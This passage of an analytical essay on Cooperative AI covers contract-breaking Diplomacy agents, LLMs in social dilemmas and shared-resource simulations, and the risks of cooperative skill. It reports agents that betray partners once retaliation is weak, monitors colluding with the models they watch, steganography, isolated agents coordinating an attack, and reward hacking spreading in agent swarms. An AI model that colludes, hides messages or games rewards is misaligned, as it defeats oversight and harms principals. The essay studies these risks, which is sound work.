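The researchers first made agreements binding. Negotiators then won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents under Propose-Choose, and up to 1.56 times as often under Mutual Proposal, with 10,000 games for each comparison. The advantage grew with the number of negotiators, so it should be largest with six negotiators and one silent agent. If every game has one winner, a ratio of 2.49 means that each negotiator won about 15.6% of games and the silent agent about 6.3%. Seven equal players would win 14.3% each, so most of the gap came from the silent agent winning less often.

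Next, the researchers let agents break their agreements. The more sophisticated cheats, called Conditional Deviators, agreed to a contract, assumed their partner would keep it, and chose the best move on that assumption. They won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their agreements. Even cheats that simply ignored their contracts won far more often than the agents that kept them.

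Kramár and colleagues tested two defences. One type of agent, once cheated, made no more deals with the cheat for the rest of the game. This greatly reduced the cheats' advantage and sometimes reversed it. The other type, called Sanctioning Agents, went further and chose moves to lower the cheat's chance of winning as well as raise their own, giving the two aims equal weight. When most players were Sanctioning Agents, the cheats won much less often than the Sanctioning Agents did.

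An agent that breaks every unfavourable contract is easy to retaliate against, so the researchers also built a Learned Deviator, which kept its agreements until the immediate gain from cheating was large enough and the other players were too weak to retaliate effectively. The researchers tuned both thresholds for play against six Sanctioning Agents. The best version kept 99.8% of its contracts under Mutual Proposal and 99.7% under Propose-Choose. It won only 1.7% and 1.0% more often, respectively, than the agents it was playing.

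Punishment therefore removed nearly all of the profit from cheating, but agents stayed honest only while the other players could still retaliate. Under Mutual Proposal, the Learned Deviator first betrayed another player at turn 82 on average, in games that averaged 101 turns. It won 53% of the games in which it cheated, though much of that must be because it waited until it was already strong. Human Diplomacy players sometimes wait in the same way.

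It is also unclear whether the punishers would keep punishing. The researchers programmed them to punish, even though doing so hurts their own position. They found that a population of Sanctioning Agents is only close to an equilibrium, so agents that kept learning might gradually stop punishing or start to cheat. Cheating was also easy to detect in this setting, because contracts had an exact form and agents could check the next move against them. Promises in ordinary language are often vaguer, and it can take longer to find out whether someone has kept them.

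### Language models in social dilemmas

Language models arrive with a great deal of knowledge about how people behave, and a researcher can put the same model into any game by describing the rules. This made it possible for Tewolde and colleagues to compare the arrangements described in the previous section. Their six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. These played the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other dilemmas:

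- In the Public Goods game, three players decide whether to contribute to a common pot.
- In the Trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns.
- In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player names a price and does best by slightly undercutting the other.

GPT-4o, the oldest model, was the only one that often cooperated with no arrangement in place. It did so about half the time, except in the Public Goods game, where it contributed in about 20% of cases.

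The researchers also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to whichever models earned most. The average scores (0 if everyone defects, 1 if everyone cooperates) moved as follows:

| Arrangement | Equal mix of models | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediators | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Competition thus made cooperation rarer without an arrangement and nearly universal with one. This is encouraging, but the simulation only changed the proportions of six existing models. It did not test whether the arrangements would still work if a developer trained a new model to exploit them.

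Models were weakest at handling reputation. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record, which gives agents little reason to build a good reputation.

### Language models sharing a resource

GovSim is the closest modern counterpart to the shared orchard. It is a simulation in which language models share a fishing lake, a pasture or a river. According to *Theory of Scene* (2026), which uses a version without discussion, the lake holds up to 100 units. All the agents take their catch at once, the remaining stock doubles up to that limit, and the lake collapses if the stock falls below 5. Five agents can therefore take 10 units each in every round indefinitely. If each takes 12, the stock falls from 100 to 80 and then to 40, and the third catch empties the lake.

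In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), the original study by Piatti and colleagues, even the best model sustained the shared resource for the full 12 months in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents that could not talk to each other overused it by 22%. The researchers suspected that the models failed to predict the effects of taking too much. Prompting them to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way made the resource last four months longer.

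In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five agents propose laws as short computer programs, which took effect automatically if they won a majority vote. Each agent needed seven fish a round. Rehm ran eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3, five times each. When the lake could feed everyone, the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds without starvation rose from 52.5% (21 of 40) to 75% (30 of 40). The improvement may be due to chance, since it was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for six comparisons (p = 0.21).

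When the lake shrank until it could no longer feed five agents, lawmaking raised the success rate only from 0% to 2.5%. Expelling a member could have saved the rest, and agents often proposed laws to do so, but when the ballot showed who would be expelled, only 1.6% of these laws passed across all settings. In a controlled test, the same expulsion law passed 8% of the time when voters saw the name of the member to be expelled and 55% of the time when the expulsion would only happen later.

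Longer reasoning and a shared reserve of 100 units each raised success in the shrunken lake to 27.5%, or 11 runs in 40. The models that reasoned longer reduced the membership in all 11 of their successful runs, while those with the reserve kept all five members in 10 of their 11. The learning agents of 2017 had also saved their orchard by removing one another, but they had no reserve and no way to agree to share one.

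### Which findings carry over

Like the earlier learning agents, language models clearly tend to overuse a shared resource, and unconditional kindness is a weakness for them too. In the dilemmas with no arrangement, GPT-4o cooperated most and earned least, averaging −0.13 on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects. In the simulation where users switched models, it eventually lost all its users. Unconditional kindness was also a problem for the guilty agents of 2018 and the prosocial agents in Melting Pot.

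The effect of ability on cooperation is still mixed. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) notes that larger commercial models sustained GovSim's resource more often, but reasoning lowered cooperation in some of the experiments in the previous section. These results fit only loosely with the 2017 idea that extra capacity helps with whichever behaviour is harder, because the models differ in much more than size.

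Guilt and envy remain largely untested. Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort the reasons models gave for their choices, and a dislike of inequality almost never appeared. But they had told every model to maximise its own points, so the result doesn't show how a model that took fairness into account would behave. They also left dilemmas that unfold over many steps, like Gathering and Cleanup, to future work.

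The contracts in their experiment and the laws in Rehm's took effect automatically, so no agent could agree to one and then ignore it. The largest gap is therefore that neither study can show whether language models would keep agreements they were free to break, or whether they would accept a loss to punish models that broke them.

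## Does skill at cooperation make AI safer?

Agents that can cooperate don't automatically make the world safer. The founding papers of Cooperative AI argue that they will on the whole, and their case comes down to four claims:

1. AI agents will increasingly deal with one another on behalf of different principals.
2. Aligning each agent with its own principal does not settle conflicts between the principals.
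3. Researchers have neglected the skills that would help.
4. Improving those skills does more good than harm.

Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who reviewed the *Nature* comment in his newsletter, saw three ways the agenda's success could lower the risk of an existential catastrophe. Agents that cooperate better should fall into fewer traps, such as failed negotiations, and agents that understand people better should be easier to align. AI that helps others cooperate could also reduce dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Shah was most hopeful about this last way because he saw the most room for improvement there. He was less sure about the method, and could imagine that training a language model on human judgements of cooperative behaviour would work better than multi-agent reinforcement learning, which now looks like a good guess.

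### Agents with different owners

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, give several reasons to expect AI agents to interact more. Progress and publicity encourage companies and armies to adopt AI, even for trading and military strategy. Agents that act on their own have an advantage over systems that wait for a person, and the more agents there are, the more often they will interact. In early 2025, systems of interacting agents were still rare or confined to controlled places like automated warehouses. The claim that agents will interact more is still partly a forecast, but it seems fairly safe, because a firm that automates its buying has to deal with sellers who have the same reasons to automate.

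The Cooperative AI Foundation published this report, and three of the report's contributors also wrote the 2020 paper, so the report is not an independent check on the agenda. Some outside experts share the concern. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one respondent suspects that people will lose control of a system of millions of interacting agents. Another considers such interactions "more a catalyst of other risks" than a separate danger.

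### Would aligned agents work it out themselves?

Alice and Bob's email assistants served their users faithfully and still failed to arrange a meeting. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* goes further, arguing that agents aligned with different people inherit those people's conflicts and will act on them too fast for any human process to intervene. It concludes that only democratic procedures can settle such conflicts. The claim about inherited conflicts is convincing, but the conclusion seems too strong, since courts and arbitrators settle many disputes without a vote, and people could require agents to wait for a ruling.

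A more serious objection is that agents clever enough to do great damage to each other should also be clever enough to avoid it. Conflict is wasteful, so there is usually a deal both sides prefer to fighting. A capable, aligned agent should find that deal, or at least consult its principal before doing anything drastic. If so, researchers should solve alignment first, because cooperation will follow from it.

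But intelligence alone doesn't remove every cause of conflict. Suppose Alice and Bob both claim something worth £100, and going to court would cost each of them £10. Alice's agent knows whether her case is strong, with an 80% chance of winning, or weak, with a 40% chance. Bob's agent considers the two equally likely. In court, Alice would expect to end up with £70 if her case is strong and £30 if it is weak. Bob's agent can make one final offer:

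- If it offers £70, Alice accepts in either case and Bob keeps £30.
- If it offers £30, Alice accepts when her case is weak, and Bob keeps £70. When her case is strong she goes to court, where Bob expects 0.2 × £100 − £10 = £10. On average he gets £40.

Bob's agent therefore offers £30. Half the time Alice and Bob end up in court and waste £20 between them, although both agents are aligned and neither has made a mistake. To prevent this, Alice's agent needs proof that her case is strong, because it would have a reason to call the case strong even if it were weak.

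Advanced agents may be much better than people at supplying proof. For example, one agent could let another inspect a copy of its program. The second agent would then have to verify that the copy was genuine and that no different version was running elsewhere. A third party that hosted both agents could vouch for this if both trusted it. More capable agents would be better at both checking and faking copies, and it is unclear which ability would improve faster.

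Commitments also create a timing problem. In Chicken, a driver who locks the steering wheel first wins, so agents may rush to bind themselves before they understand each other. Once both have done so, being clever won't help them. Consulting a principal won't help either if the agent has to act before the principal can answer.

A more modest objection is that aligned AI assistants could do the research on cooperation later, and much faster than people can now. This seems right for some problems, and is a reason to concentrate on the ones that can't wait, such as early commitments and the way developers train agents today. For instance, if a developer keeps whichever of two agents scores higher, an agent can improve its chance of being kept by giving up 1 point to make its rival lose 3. Such training could produce spiteful agents. Judging each agent against a fixed standard would remove this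 incentive, and might do some good even if the agents turned out to be misaligned in other ways.

Giving alignment priority is reasonable, because a deal between two agents is of little use to people whom neither agent obeys, though research on cooperation is not redundant.

### Were the skills neglected?

The 2020 paper's evidence that machine learning neglected cooperation is the citation comparison described earlier, in which 10–15% of the field's multi-agent citations went to work on pure conflict. The share was 4% in other multi-agent research and 2% in economics. This suggests that machine-learning researchers were unusually fond of games like chess. It is weaker evidence that they neglected cooperation, because most of their citations went to other work. The comparison also doesn't show how the rest was divided between work on mixed motives, where trust and bargaining matter, and work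 on teams with a single goal.

Work on pure conflict can also be useful for cooperation. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of counterfactual regret minimisation, a method in which a program learns from how much better its other options would have done. Researchers developed it for poker and later used it to improve agents in mixed-motive games.

The gap was already closing in 2020, when Dafoe and colleagues noted that researchers were turning to cooperative games such as Hanabi and that work on mixed motives, including alliances and tax policy, was growing. Their paper then led to a dedicated foundation, and the recent experiments with language models in social dilemmas are all about mixed motives. The citation figures are therefore out of date. A narrower kind of neglect probably remains. Hammond and colleagues complained in 2025 that developers were still building and testing AI systems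 in isolation, even though those systems would soon interact.

### Gains at other people's expense

The claim that better cooperative skills do more good than harm is the hardest to defend. By definition, cooperation benefits the people who take part, but not necessarily anyone else. Dafoe and colleagues point out that reputation systems on the dark web help criminals trust one another, and that interest groups often work together to take wealth from the rest of society without producing more. Greater unity within one country can also endanger its rivals.

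Collusion does harm by undermining useful competition. In the meeting-room auction described earlier, Alice bid £10, Bob bid £7, and Alice won and paid £7. Suppose their assistants agree instead that Bob will bid nothing and Alice will pay him £3. Alice now gets the room for £3 in total, so her gain rises from £3 to £7. Bob gets £3 instead of nothing, and the room's owner loses £7. The agreement is also fairly stable, because Alice's £10 would still win if Bob broke it and bid £7. The assistants need the same skills to reach this deal as they do to arrange a meeting.

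Alice still gets the room, so the two bidders merely take £7 from the owner. Price-fixing is usually worse, because some customers stop buying and the public loses more than the sellers gain. Dafoe and colleagues cite research in economics and law suggesting that pricing algorithms may make collusion more likely even if firms never communicate.

Collusion is especially important for AI safety because some safety plans rely on AI systems not cooperating. A developer may use one model to monitor another, or set two models to find faults in each other's work. A monitor that colludes with the model it is watching is useless as a monitor, however cooperative it is. Hammond and colleagues note that a growing number of safety proposals involve several AI systems, and they list collusion as a risk for such schemes. They also list steganography, which means hiding messages in innocent-looking content.

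### Threats, punishment and rivalry

All four abilities that support cooperation can also support coercion, which means getting something from others through threats or force. An agent that understands people can learn their weaknesses, and one that knows how to sound honest can deceive them. Institutions can be used to make people obey.

Commitment is the clearest case of a cooperative skill that can also be used for harm. Suppose an attacker can spend £1 to wipe files worth £10 to Alice. If he can't commit to doing it, she can ignore his threat, because carrying it out would cost him £1 and gain him nothing. If he can bind himself to wipe the files unless she pays £9, she is better off paying. A device that lets Alice's assistant make a believable promise could also let the attacker make this threat believable.

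Researchers can't simply leave coercion out, because cooperation often depends on it. Legal contracts work partly because each side accepts a penalty for breaking them, and the would-be cheats in Diplomacy kept their agreements only while others could retaliate. Dafoe and colleagues add that competition between groups has probably driven much of the cooperation within them. Making groups of agents compete may therefore be a good way to teach them to cooperate, but it would probably teach them to coerce as well.

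### The authors' replies

Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize that large and widely shared improvements in cooperative skill tend to make people better off overall, but they don't claim that every improvement is good.

Their first argument is that cooperation benefits the participants directly, while harm to outsiders is a second-order effect that the direct benefits will often outweigh. But a second-order effect can still be large. In the auction, the owner lost exactly as much as Alice and Bob gained. If the skills are widely shared, the owner may have an assistant that can detect the deal or set a minimum price. Sharing them does less for people who aren't involved in a deal and may never hear of it.

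The authors also argue that gains in cooperative skill add up, while gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, just as two chess players who both train remain evenly matched. Even destructive abilities may cancel out through deterrence. They point out that leaders with nuclear weapons have been much less aggressive towards each other. However, the absence of nuclear war so far is weak evidence that deterrence is safe, because a single failure could be catastrophic. The argument also assumes that both sides improve at a similar rate. AI agents could easily become better at coordinating than the people who supervise them, in which case the gains would not cancel out.

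The third argument is that, historically, larger cooperative structures have tended to do better than smaller, rival ones, from single cells to animals and from tribes to states. This is some evidence that cooperation is effective, but effective groups aren't always good for their members or neighbours; many large states, for example, grew by conquest.

Dafoe and colleagues also suggest prioritizing skills that help cooperation more than coercion. Cheap talk may be one such skill, because an agent can ignore messages that don't benefit it. Trusted mediators and hardware that verifies observations may help honest agents more than liars. Contracts that need everyone's consent may be safer than commitments one party can make alone.

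These suggestions are sensible protections against coercion, but they do little about collusion, which is probably the largest gap in the paper's reply. The owner of the meeting room can't protect herself by ignoring messages between Alice and Bob, because she never sees them. Requiring consent doesn't prevent price-fixing either, because everyone who signs the agreement consents to it.

### Agents that helped each other misbehave

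Hammond and colleagues divide multi-agent failures into miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to work together; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate when people don't want them to. Better cooperative skills should reduce miscoordination and conflict but make collusion easier. They also treat the power to make commitments as partly a danger, and list limits on it among the possible remedies. They don't estimate how often each failure will occur, and they call for better tests to find out.

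METR, an independent evaluator, reported a case of collusion between AI agents in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined an attack.

The agents METR describes cooperated effectively toward their own aims. They were not acting for rival owners, so the case is poor evidence about bargaining between principals. The failure was vertical, between a principal and its agents, and the agents' ability to coordinate made it larger. METR's account also casts some doubt on the *Nature* comment's claim that cooperative intelligence is unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other research, although cooperating is much easier for agents that want the same thing.

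Bad behaviour can also spread among agents without a plan. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Sumer Vaid, November 2026) found that among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Many conventions spread by neighbours copying each other, which takes less skill than negotiating a contract. An agent that readily follows its group may pick up a bad norm as easily as a good one.

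Neither METR nor Vaid measured the benefits of cooperation, so their findings can't show that it does more harm than good. They do suggest that its value depends heavily on alignment. If agents already have goals their principals don't share, making them better at working together is likely to make matters worse. This is a reason to favour arrangements that outsiders can inspect, such as public contracts and verifiable identities, over skills that mainly help agents make private deals.

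### Graepel's own view of agents

Graepel's public comments in 2026 concern a different weakness of AI agents: people can't tell why the agents act as they do. He told Butcher that even in hindsight nobody can really understand what an agent did, because the only evidence is its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. He thinks this record leaves out much of why the agent made its decisions, and that more scaling "will never give you an auditable reasoning trace" that people can trust. He also thinks current models can't have reliable guardrails. If he is right about the traces, investigators should be cautious about any motive they infer from what agents wrote, including in the attack METR investigated.

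He traces the problem to the way language models store knowledge in their weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Nobody can look up a single fact there and see what supports it. His company, Metis Reasoning, proposes to separate knowledge from reasoning. Neural networks would still interpret language and images, but the system would keep an explicit record of its knowledge, with the certainty of each item and the evidence for it. People could inspect and edit this record, and control who has access to it.

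According to Constantin, the company's white paper, *The Age of Reasoning*, describes a separate judgement system that would accept a new claim only if the evidence supported it. The system would choose each step by how much it was likely to reduce uncertainty. Suppose a machine fault has four equally likely possible causes. A test that always rules out two of them leaves two. A test that can only confirm or exclude one cause leaves one a quarter of the time and three otherwise, or 2.5 on average, so the first test is better by this measure.

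Graepel calls the design a generalisation of AlphaGo, which combined neural networks with a search through possible moves. The white paper's example is AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's network estimated the chance of a human expert playing that move at about one in 10,000, and the founders credit search and evaluation with finding it. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, whereas a system working on medicine or robotics must first determine what counts as evidence.

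Graepel has a commercial interest in this diagnosis. He is reportedly raising a large investment round, and he says that systems of this kind could eventually replace all existing AI. At its launch in October 2026, Metis had a prototype that Graepel said could reason about PhD-level scientific problems, but the scientists who had tested it were connected to the founders' biotechnology ventures. The company had published no independent benchmarks. Graepel expected a version for outside testing within three to six months.

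People can also sometimes check a model's argument without trusting its reasoning trace. Several of the mathematical proofs that AI systems found in 2026 are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so their validity doesn't depend on how the systems found them.

These proofs address only part of Graepel's complaint. Lean can check a proof, but it can't determine why an agent joined an attack, and most advice about medicine or business has no formal proof to check. Metis's design would not necessarily reveal motives either, because a record of what an agent knows doesn't show its goals. The neural networks that turn documents into entries in that record could also misread the documents.

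If the design works, it could also be useful between agents. Bob's agent would have made a fair offer if it could have inspected a trustworthy record of the evidence in Alice's case. Neither Butcher nor Constantin reports Graepel making this connection, and his stated aims for Metis are reliability, safety and auditability.
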